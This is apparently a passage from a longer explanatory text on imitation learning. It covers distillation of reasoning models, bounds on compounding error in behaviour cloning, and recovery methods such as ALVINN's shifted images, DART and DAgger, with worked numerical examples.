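Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar explanation in *LIMO*. Their model scored 57.1 per cent on AIME problems after training on 817 examples, whereas earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5 per cent with about a hundred times as much data. They too chose their examples selectively, from tens of millions of candidate problems. On this explanation, pretraining had already made the right move fairly likely at each step, and a few demonstrations made it more likely.

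Training one model on another's outputs is a form of *distillation*. Several developers have compared it directly with reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much stronger R1 did better on every benchmark than a model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the averages as 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the other. Mistral made a similar comparison and found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91.

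The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the clearest figures on computing time. Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been distilled once and trained it further with two methods separately. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while *on-policy distillation* raised it from the same starting score to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU-hours.

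In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in it. This is a form of *interactive imitation learning*, in which the expert labels situations that the learner reaches. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as a combination of reinforcement learning, where the student practises on its own attempts, and supervised fine-tuning, where it gets feedback on every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers in this way to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, its largest model.

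The student saves so much partly because the teacher has already done the exploring. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised a small model's AIME score from 10 to above 41 per cent in 150 updates, when reinforcement learning had reached only about 25. But the teacher had already gone through reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, so a fair account of the cost would include that training, though a developer can spread it over many students. Ordinary on-policy distillation was less dependable in the same experiments. On a set of logic puzzles, it improved the student at first but collapsed midway through training.

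Imitation doesn't always require a stronger teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model is both the teacher, which is given a worked solution, and the student, which is given only the question. The method used between an eighth and a quarter as many tokens as reinforcement learning, but it still needs a source of worked solutions.

These results qualify the 2023 finding but do not overturn it. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that narrow imitation worked and that a better base model helped more than additional data. The later work shows that narrow imitation can extend to difficult reasoning if the base model is strong enough.

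Distillation may still copy some of the teacher's style without the judgement behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' reasoning on a problem with the time people take over it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1 but only 0.34 for models distilled from it, lower than the 0.53 for their own base models. The distilled models had learned to reason at length, but not to adjust that length to the problem. The comparison measures effort rather than accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the gains on mathematics tests.

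### The price of demonstrations

The most obvious requirement of imitation is the expert's time. A driver could train Pomerleau's ALVINN in about five minutes by driving normally, but demonstrations are rarely so easy to collect. *LIMA* (2023), an early experiment in fine-tuning a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, reports that constructing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale up.

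The Minecraft project was affordable because the players had already recorded themselves for other reasons. Baker and colleagues estimate that about $2,000 of contractor data would have been enough to label the online videos, and that 100 hours of recordings might be enough. If the $2,000 bought those 100 hours, the rate was $20 an hour, and 70,000 hours of contractor play would have cost $1.4 million. The team estimated that a labelled dataset of about that size would cost millions of dollars.

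Robots have no ready-made supply of demonstrations equivalent to this. A video of someone washing a cup doesn't record the motor commands that would make a robot arm do the same, and a human hand moves differently from a gripper. Developers often collect demonstrations through *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. If each operator controls one robot, an hour of demonstrations takes at least an hour of the operator's time and an hour of the robot's, plus the time to reset the scene. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours of demonstrations would occupy one operator for at least five years.

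Reinforcement learning can need far less human labour than imitation with a good simulator and an easily computed reward, because a developer can run thousands of simulated attempts at once. Imitation has a larger advantage when attempts are slow or dangerous, or when early success is very unlikely.

Demonstrations also become less useful when repeated. A second demonstration of the safe adds nothing to the first. On a real road, where the driver's steering varies a little, more recordings help to average out the variation, but slowly. If the errors are independent, the error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. Recordings of one road don't show the learner what to do at a junction on another, however many there are, so recording a new road is often more useful than recording the old one again.

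Muennighoff and colleagues found little benefit from more data of the same general kind. Training on all 59,000 problems took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen 1,000, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem. In Minecraft, training the labelling network on more than about 100 hours of contractor recordings brought little or no improvement in crafting. But the cloned policy made crafting tables only after training on more than 5,000 hours of play, and stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then on recordings of contractors building houses.

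## Why do small mistakes grow when a cloned policy acts?

During a rollout, a cloned policy's mistakes can lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. Christian calls these "cascading errors", but the usual technical name is *compounding error*. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next.

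### A loss that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, and each step has a loss between 0 (no failure) and 1 (complete failure). Over T steps, the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the argument has three parts.

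1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation that the expert meets. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate on the expert's situations at that step.
2. After the first mistake, the training error gives no information about how the policy will behave. At worst it loses every step that remains, which is never more than T.
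3. The expected loss is therefore at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). Since the error rates average ε, they add up to Tε, and the loss is at most T²ε.

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that one mistake can ruin.

Take an error rate of 1 per cent and a task of 100 steps. If every mistake is permanent, the policy loses step k unless it got all of the first k steps right, which has a probability of 0.99ᵏ. The expected number of lost steps is

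Σ (1 − 0.99ᵏ) ≈ 37

with k running from 1 to 100. If a mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The same calculation for other horizons gives these figures:

| Horizon | Steps lost if every mistake is permanent | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

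Doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps makes the permanent losses almost four times as large. Over longer horizons the growth slows, because a policy can't lose more steps than the task has. The bound is only informative while Tε is well below 1, and at 100 steps it allows the policy to lose every step.

Some tasks really do produce quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, each time using the previous item. The expected number of mistakes is

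T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/4ε + 1/2

This formula fits a program that writes a row of 0s and 1s in which each digit depends on the one before. After one slip, every later digit is wrong until a second slip reverses the error. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the program gets one digit in 100 wrong when it is given the correct previous digit each time, but about 29 when it has to rely on its own output.

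The result also holds for tasks without a fixed end. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, studied tasks that go on forever, with each reward weighted slightly less than the one before. Their bound for behaviour cloning again contains the square of the effective horizon, which is 100 steps if the weight falls by 1 per cent per step.

### What recoverability means

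Tasks differ in how much harm one wrong action can do. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A task is *recoverable* if u is small compared with the horizon. In the 100-step example, u is 1 if a mistake spoils only one step and 100 if a mistake at the start ruins the whole run. Driving on a wide, empty road is recoverable because a competent driver who finds the car half a metre off centre can steer back within seconds. On a cliff road without a barrier, the driver may be unable to recover from the same half-metre error.

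Ross and colleagues prove that a policy loses at most uTε, which grows linearly with the horizon T if u stays fixed. The bound comes from comparing a run in which the learner acts for t steps before the expert takes over with one in which the expert takes over a step earlier. The two runs differ in who chooses the action at step t. Letting the learner choose adds at most u to the loss if it disagrees with the expert, and nothing if it agrees. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives uTε.

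In this bound, however, ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches, whereas behaviour cloning only makes the error rate small in the expert's situations. Recoverability describes what the expert could do after a mistake, and a cloned policy may never have seen the expert do it. For example, recordings of a driver who never drifts half a metre off centre don't show how to steer back. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, yet the number of mistakes a cloned policy makes can still grow with T². To benefit from recoverability, the learner usually has to see the expert's actions in situations that the learner itself has reached, and the method DAgger provides these.

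### Counting runs instead of steps

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard theoretical argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues argue that it is too pessimistic about cloning because it starts from an error rate per step. Suppose a policy errs on 1 per cent of all steps, in runs of 100 steps. Its mistakes could be scattered so that 63 per cent of runs contain at least one, or it could get every step wrong in one run out of every hundred. The error rate per step is the same in both cases, but the scattered mistakes can ruin far more runs.

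Scattered mistakes are also easier to detect in training, because a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in most runs would fail to match most of the demonstrations. Training that selects for a good fit would therefore reject it. This leads to a short proof for a simple case. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the policy class contains |Π| deterministic policies including the expert's own, and training finds a policy that fits all n demonstrations perfectly.

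1. Consider a policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction q of runs. The chance that it fits all n demonstrations is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn).
2. The chance that any policy this bad fits them all is at most |Π| × exp(−qn).
3. That chance falls below a chosen level δ once q exceeds ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy therefore departs from the expert in no more than this fraction of runs.

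With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 5 per cent, the fraction of runs in which the policy departs from the expert is 1.7 per cent, however long the runs are. This also holds when the policy is in control, because its runs and the expert's look the same until their first disagreement. At worst, the policy loses every step of the runs in which it departs from the expert. The expected loss is then at most 1.7 steps in a task of 100 and 17 steps in a task of 1,000, so it grows in proportion to the horizon. In the older calculation, 1.7 per cent would be the error rate per step, and multiplying it by T² would give a maximum loss of 168 steps in a task of 100, which is more steps than the task has.

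If training stops slightly short of a perfect fit, a policy chosen by counting mistakes can again lose an amount that grows with T². Foster and colleagues therefore use log loss. The log loss summed over a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of actions, so minimising it fits whole runs rather than separate steps. They prove that log-loss cloning has nearly the same guarantee, with somewhat larger constants, and that stopping slightly short of the best fit adds a loss that grows no faster with the horizon than the total reward available.

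Their bounds for a deterministic expert depend on two features of the task. Rewards are *sparse* if the total for a run is at most some fixed R, such as one point for arriving, and *dense* if each step can earn up to one point, so that the total can reach T. A policy *shares parameters* across steps if it uses the same network throughout the run, as nearly all practical systems do. Leaving out constants, the expected loss is at most:

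| Rewards | Parameters shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | R log\|Π\| / n | T R log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Dense | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log\|Π₁\| / n |

Here |Π₁| is the number of policies available for a single step (the largest such number, if it varies). The last column has an extra factor of T because each step has its own policy, which multiplies the number of combinations. A thousand options at each of 100 steps make 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations, whose logarithm is 100 times as large as for one step. Growth is still quadratic in the bottom right cell, where earlier work had shown this to be unavoidable for a learner with only recordings.

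### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in two simulated tasks. One was Walker2d, in which a stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and the other was Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the imitators were networks of the same design that started from random weights. The team rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

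In Walker2d, the gap between imitator and expert hardly changed as the horizon grew. In Beamrider it shrank slightly, and the team suspects this is because longer demonstrations also contain more data. Because of the rescaling, a constant gap means the imitator loses a constant share of the total reward. Its loss in unscaled points would therefore grow linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

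The imitators did get worse with a longer horizon in two other tasks. In one, a small language model learned to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. In the other, a car on a grid had to avoid obstacles, though the effect was mild. The team attributes this to the expert itself becoming more complicated as these tasks get longer, which makes it harder to learn from a given number of demonstrations. Their evidence is indirect. They use the sizes of the weights in the expert's network as a rough measure of its complexity, and these grew considerably with the horizon in the bracket task and much less in the car task.

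### What the favourable result assumes

The results for deterministic experts don't cover human drivers, who don't always do the same thing in the same situation. For an expert whose actions vary at random, the bound with dense rewards becomes T√(log|Π|/n). Halving the loss then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and keeping the loss below a fixed number of steps can require demonstrations in proportion to T². Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the expert during training. The number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with T if no single action changes the expert's eventual total reward much, for better or worse, which is a condition similar to recoverability.

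The assumption that the policy class contains the expert is probably harder to satisfy. It holds by design in the experiments, because the imitator's network could represent the expert's exactly. But a driver may react to things that the camera doesn't record. When no available policy matches the expert, the class is *misspecified*, and more data can't reduce the error to zero. If the best available policy still errs on 1 per cent of steps, a policy chosen by counting mistakes can again fall short of the expert by an amount that grows quadratically with the number of steps.

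Foster and colleagues give a bound for log loss without this extra factor of T, but it uses a stricter measure of misspecification, the χ² divergence between the expert's whole runs and the policy's. This divergence can itself grow with the horizon. If each step independently contributed a divergence of 0.01, the divergence for 100 steps would be 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7. Foster and colleagues leave a fuller study of misspecification to later work.

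### Steering angles are never exactly right

The proof that counts runs also requires that the policy can match the expert exactly. A language model can choose the same word as a writer, but a car that steers 3.001 degrees where the driver chose 3 degrees has, strictly speaking, made a mistake. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in which a learner estimates a smooth curve from n exact measurements. Its average error can shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point can still be zero. With continuous actions, the policy therefore departs from the expert in essentially every run, and the size of the departures matters more than their number.

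What happens next depends on whether the departures shrink or grow. Suppose the car is one millimetre off course and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1. After 100 steps it is

0.001 × 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.8

metres off course. If each step multiplied the deviation by 0.9 instead, it would be far too small to measure. This example shows only that an *unstable* system, in which deviations grow, can turn a tiny error into a large one. Anyone who has tried to balance a broom on one finger would expect that.

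In their main result, Simchowitz and colleagues consider a system that is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it, so the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially in both cases. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly, without sudden changes, to what it observes. Even so, they prove that in some tasks every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, although its error on the expert's data is small. The same holds if the imitator adds random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. The error grows by at least 5 per cent per step, or a factor of about 130 over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is.

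The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections, and the learner doesn't know which one it is in. Each system has two coordinates, x and y, and its own expert. In the relevant demonstrations x is always zero, so they show the experts' response to y, which is the same in both systems, but not their response to x. Let a be the strength of the learner's response to x. If the learner copies the experts' response to y, and the adjustable constant in the construction is one half, each step multiplies a deviation in x by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B.

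| Learner's response to x | Multiplier in system A | Multiplier in system B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as expert A's (a = −1.5) | 0 | −2.375 |
| Same as expert B's (a = 0.875) | 2.375 | 0 |
| Best compromise (a = −0.3125) | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, and no value of a achieves this in both systems. Even with the best compromise, a deviation of 0.001 would exceed 1 after 41 steps. System A settles by itself because y pulls x back towards zero, but the experts' response to y cancels this pull. A learner that copies that response also cancels the pull, without having learned what should replace it.

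The initial deviation comes from another part of the task, where the learner estimates a curved function from a limited number of examples and gets it slightly wrong. The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner doesn't interact with the system and ends up with a policy of this simple kind. It wouldn't apply to a learner that knew how the system responds to its actions, because it could choose only policies that keep the system stable.

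The problem is worse if the system is unstable when left alone, because errors can then double at every step. No choice of policy prevents this, even one that is randomized or remembers the whole run. This result again assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, but it holds only if the system has enough dimensions for the length of the task.

In simulations of a system based on the two-coordinate construction, ordinary cloning with squared error got worse in rollouts during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first but did better than all the learned policies, because the system's own stability kept those errors from building up. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, by contrast, policies with lower log loss on held-out demonstrations tended to earn more reward.

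Walker2d also has continuous actions, so its results show that errors do not always grow exponentially with such actions. This is compatible with the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, which shows that exponential growth occurs in some tasks, but not that it occurs in ordinary ones. Their tasks are designed to defeat the learner, and there is no reason to expect driving on a road to resemble them. But the proof rules out a general guarantee based only on a stable system, a smooth expert and a small training error.

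### Ways out of exponential error

More varied demonstrations are one remedy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrated situations are spread smoothly over a region instead of lying along a thin line. The error in use is then at most the training error times a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon, plus a term for situations near the region's edge. In the two-coordinate example, demonstrations with small deviations in x would show how the expert corrects them. Small random disturbances to the expert's actions can produce this variety.

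A more complex policy can also help. Suppose each step multiplies a single coordinate x by the same factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. If the learner adds a correction that is always the same multiple of x, the deviation grows in at least one of the two cases. If it instead subtracts 1.1x at the first step and adds 1.1x at the second, one of these corrections brings x to zero. In the worse case, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.0022 before it disappears.

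The learner can also choose between the two corrections at random. Each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the deviation completely, so the chance that it remains after ten steps is about one in a thousand, but if it does, it will have grown a great deal. A third option is to switch abruptly between the two corrections as the size of the deviation changes.

These strategies exploit the details of the construction, and nobody would program a car this way. But they suggest another reason why action chunks and diffusion policies succeed. Designers usually adopt these methods so that a policy can choose between different ways of doing a task. While a policy carries out a chunk, it doesn't react to new observations, so it can't amplify its own deviation through a wrong correction. If the system is stable by itself, the deviation shrinks during the chunk. In the simulations, a diffusion policy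 accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further, even though the expert had only one way of doing the task. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Dividing the steering range into a fixed list of angles does not solve the problem. The policy can then match the expert's choice from the list exactly, but rounding to these angles introduces small errors that can grow in the same way.

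### When cloning is enough

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts tasks into three regimes. It assumes unlimited demonstrations in order to separate compounding error from a shortage of data.

| Regime | Can the policy class represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the situations that the learner reaches? | Bound on cloning's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
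| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | T²ε |

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner meets any situation at most C times as often as the expert does. Its error rate in its own situations is therefore at most C times its error rate in the expert's, so the bound uTε becomes TCuε. Suppose C is 5, the policy errs in 1 per cent of the expert's situations, each mistake loses one step, and the task has 100 steps. The loss is then at most 5 steps. In the hard regime, the learner can reach situations that the expert never visits, so there is no such limit, and quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can help repeatedly during training.

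Spencer and colleagues found that the benchmarks commonly used at the time all fell in the easy regime. Plain cloning did very well on them, even though earlier papers had used the same benchmarks to demonstrate compounding error. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which the policy can't represent the expert. The Walker2d and Beamrider results have the same limitation, because the imitators' networks could represent the experts exactly.

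The work on continuous actions shows that small errors can grow even in the easy regime. A policy that is able to represent the expert can still be slightly wrong almost everywhere when it learns from a finite number of demonstrations, and even stable systems can magnify these errors. In this setting, it helps most to have demonstrations that spread over the surrounding situations, a condition that closely resembles what distinguishes the Goldilocks regime from the hard one.

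A human driver's recordings may fall into different regimes on different parts of the same road. Drivers wander a little within their lane, so the recordings contain many small corrections, and a policy that can't represent everything the driver does may still learn to stay near the centre. Few drivers record themselves leaving the road, so the policy has almost nothing to copy once the car has two wheels on the gravel, and another thousand hours of careful driving would add little.

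## How can a learner be taught to recover from its mistakes?

Careful demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake. A designer can create these missing examples artificially, ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached, or let the learner practise until it works out how to recover by itself.

### Pictures of mistakes that nobody made

Pomerleau encountered this problem when he began training ALVINN to imitate a human driver. The driver kept the van in the middle of the road, so the training data had no examples of how to return there. Having the driver swerve on purpose would only partly have helped, because the software would also have recorded the swerves as behaviour to copy.

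Pomerleau's solution was to make 14 altered copies of each camera image. Each copy showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the left or right of its true position and turned by up to 6 degrees. The software chose the shift and rotation at random, then calculated the new view geometrically from the camera's known position and angle relative to the ground.

Each copy also needed a new label, because the driver's steering was right only for the van's true position. The software chose the direction that would undo the shift and bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. Suppose the driver was going straight, the point was 10 metres ahead, and a copy showed the van one metre too far to the right. The arc from there to the point has a radius of

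(10² + 1²) / (2 × 1) = 50.5 metres

so the label would be a gentle left turn of that radius. The driver supplied the destination, and a formula supplied the correction.

More cameras can replace some of this geometry. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), engineers at NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera recorded roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were too far to the left. The engineers labelled its images with steering that would bring the car back to the right place and heading within two seconds. Software still produced the other shifts and all the rotations by distorting the nearest camera's image. The distortion works for flat ground but warps anything that stands above it, such as cars, poles and trees. Once trained, the network needed only the centre camera.

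Cameras can also point in different directions. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes setups in which one camera points forward and to the left, with its images labelled "turn right", and another points forward and to the right, with its images labelled "turn left". An angled camera mimics a car with the wrong heading, whereas an offset camera mimics a car in the wrong part of the lane.

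Christian's other example of this method is a Swiss project in which a hiker walked mountain trails with three cameras on his head, one facing forward and one angled to each side. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016) used such images to train a network to classify whether the trail lay to the left, to the right or straight ahead. The camera that took each image determined its label, so nobody had to label the images by hand. The network was about as accurate as people on the same task, and the team reported preliminary flights in which it guided a small drone along trails that were new to it.

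The hiker in this project demonstrates only where the trail is, by walking along it. A drone doesn't move like a hiker, so the designers had to decide how sharply it should turn when the network detects that the trail is to the left. NVIDIA's engineers had started with a similar task. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a first trial in which they mounted three GoPro cameras on the front of a car and trained a network to identify which camera had taken each image.

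These methods cost little and never put a bad policy in control, but the designer must be able to predict what a mistake will look like and calculate how to correct it. As Christian says in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, few environments offer such obvious data on "what things would look like if you were screwing up". A shifted image can't show what a robot should do after it has knocked over a cup. Even on a road, the method covers only the mistakes the designer has included. ALVINN's altered images went no further than 1.25 metres to either side, and a still image doesn't show that the van is skidding.

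### Disturbing the expert

Another way to obtain examples of recovery is to have software add random disturbances to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the expert has to correct the results. For example, if a driver steers straight and the software turns the wheels 2 degrees to the right, the car drifts and the driver steers back. The training data contain the steering the driver chose, not the disturbed version, so the policy learns the correction without learning the error.

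The size of the disturbance matters. If it is too small, the expert never gets far enough off course to show anything new, and if it is too large, the expert can't do the task. *DART* (2017) proposes making the disturbances about as large as the errors that the trained policy will make. To estimate these, the designer trains a first policy on a few demonstrations and compares its predictions with the expert's actions in demonstrations that it has not seen. For a single steering angle, the best-fitting bell curve of noise has the variance

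σ² = (1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

If the policy's errors on four images are 1, −1, 2 and −2 degrees, the variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6 degrees.

When an action has several components, the noise can also be larger in some directions than in others. *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) applied the method to a robot that used a camera image to choose where to grasp the bedding. The first policy made larger errors horizontally than vertically, so the noise was also larger horizontally. The researchers then scaled the noise to match the error of about 30 pixels that they knew from earlier experiments.

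*DART* reports tests on four simulated walking and running tasks, and on a real robot that people taught to grasp objects in clutter. In the hardest simulation, which used a humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's total reward by only 5 per cent during training. An expert who stays in control can usually correct for a small disturbance before it leads to a large failure.

However, random noise that is independent at each step does not imitate a policy's repeated errors well. If each step pushes a car about a centimetre to one side at random and nothing corrects it, 100 pushes would typically leave it about 10 centimetres off course, because most of them cancel out. A policy that errs by a centimetre to the same side each time would leave it a metre off course. Disturbances that last for several steps imitate such errors better. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* shows an example of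 steering noise that makes a car drift to the right.

### How DAgger works

Nobody has to guess which mistakes the learner will make if the learner makes them itself and the expert then supplies the right actions. This is the idea behind DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their analysis of recoverability. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
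2. The policy takes control for one or more rollouts while software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in testing.

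If the first policy tends to drift to the left, its rollout contains many images from the left side of the road, and the expert labels them with steering to the right. The next policy drifts less but may cut corners, so the expert corrects that in the next round. Keeping the old data prevents later policies from repeating old mistakes as they learn to avoid new ones.

Christian describes DAgger differently, saying that the person and the machine "stochastically trade off control of the car", with the person in control less often as the machine improves. Ross and colleagues allow this. At each step in round i, the system carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise. The designer could set βᵢ to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on in successive rounds, so the expert's share depends on the round number rather than on how well the learner drives. But in the simplest version,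 the expert controls the first round and the learner controls all the others. Ross and colleagues write that this version often works best, and they used it in their driving experiment.

### Falling off Star Track

The experiment used Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The track, called Star Track, floats in space, so a kart that leaves the road falls off, and the game puts it back in the centre of the road. A person steered with a joystick while the kart moved at a fixed speed. The learner was a simple linear formula that converted the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering value five times a second. Each round was one lap, which took a little over three minutes and produced about 1,000 labelled images.

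Ross and colleagues compared DAgger with plain cloning and with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that keeps its old policies and chooses among them at random.

| Method | Who drives while the program collects data | Falls per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | The expert, on every lap | No improvement with more laps |
| SMILe | A random mixture of the expert and earlier policies | About 2 after 20 rounds |
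| DAgger | The expert on the first lap, then the learner | Almost none after 5 rounds, none after 15 |

More laps by the expert didn't help cloning because the laps were nearly identical. DAgger's first 15 rounds amount to only about 50 minutes of driving, so the improvement came from which situations the expert labelled rather than from a large number of labels.

A second experiment used the platform game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations didn't show how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's rollouts reached those positions. In this experiment, DAgger did slightly better when the expert shared control, averaging a distance of 3,030 per stage compared with 2,980, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Ross and colleagues suggest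 that without the expert's help, the early rounds produced too many images of Mario stuck in the same place.

### What "no regret" means

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, the study of learners that must make a choice in each round before finding out how good it was. In each round of DAgger, the learner chooses a policy and then finds out how often this policy disagrees with the expert in the situations it reaches. The learner's *regret* is its average error over all rounds minus the average error of the single policy that would have done best on the same situations. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

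Suppose the best single policy would have made mistakes in 1 per cent of the situations from all rounds, and the regret is 0.5 percentage points. The learner's policies then made mistakes in 1.5 per cent of situations on average, with each policy judged on the situations it reached itself. At least one policy must have done no worse than that average. If one mistake loses at most one step when the expert takes over afterwards, that policy loses at most 1.5 steps in a task of 100. Cloning provides no such limit on mistakes in the situations the learner itself reaches.

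The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. Finding the best one requires testing the policies, although a policy picked at random from the sequence satisfies the same bound on average. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the horizon if each round includes unlimited rollouts. If each round includes only a few, the paper's bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the horizon.

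The proof also requires a loss shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. The loss for the linear formula used on Star Track has this shape, but a neural network's generally doesn't. The policy class must also contain a policy that does well in both the expert's situations and the learner's. If the best available policy errs in 20 per cent of those situations, DAgger may do no better.

### Steering a car that doesn't respond

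DAgger has to run policies that are still bad, especially in the early rounds, when the learner has had the fewest corrections. In the humanoid simulation, the policies that DAgger executed during training earned 80 per cent less reward than the expert, according to *DART*. Running them in a simulation wastes computing time, but a real humanoid robot would keep falling over.

Labelling is also harder than driving. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond, and eases off. In DAgger, the person turns the wheel but the learner steers the car. If the car keeps drifting left, the person may turn further and further right, and so record a sharper correction than they would have made if they were controlling the car. A planning program like the Super Mario expert doesn't have this problem and can label as many situations as the designer wants.

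The expert and the learner may also have different plans. Suppose a crate lies in the road and the learner has begun to pass it on the left, but the expert would have gone right. The expert may label the next images "right" out of habit, although the safest action is now to continue left. With enough of these labels, the learner could learn to steer the car back towards the crate.

Letting the person take over avoids some of these problems. In HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, the person watches the learner drive, takes control when something looks wrong, and gives it back once the car is safe. The learner trains on the actions the person took while in control. These labels come from real driving, with the usual feedback, and the person can stop a bad policy before it does damage.

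However, takeovers leave out much of what DAgger records. If the person intervenes only when the car is about to leave the road, the data show how to steer back from the edge but not how to avoid approaching it. The learner can't learn this by copying the seconds before the takeover, because they contain its own mistake. It could assume its actions were acceptable whenever the person didn't take over, but people can be slow or inattentive, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 27 metres during a one-second delay.

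Someone also has to watch the learner the whole time, unless the learner can decide when to ask for help. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes EnsembleDAgger, which trains several policies on the same data and asks for help when they disagree about what to do. A related method, ThriftyDAgger, asks when a situation seems unfamiliar or risky, up to a limited number of requests. Relying on disagreement is risky because policies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and then the learner doesn't ask for help.

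### A stronger language model as the expert

Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words. The program identified one letter at a time, using its previous guess as a clue to the next. It got 82 per cent of letters right without this clue, 83.6 per cent when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent when trained on its own guesses with DAgger. The improvement was small, probably because most of the evidence came from the image of the current letter and only one clue from the program's own output.

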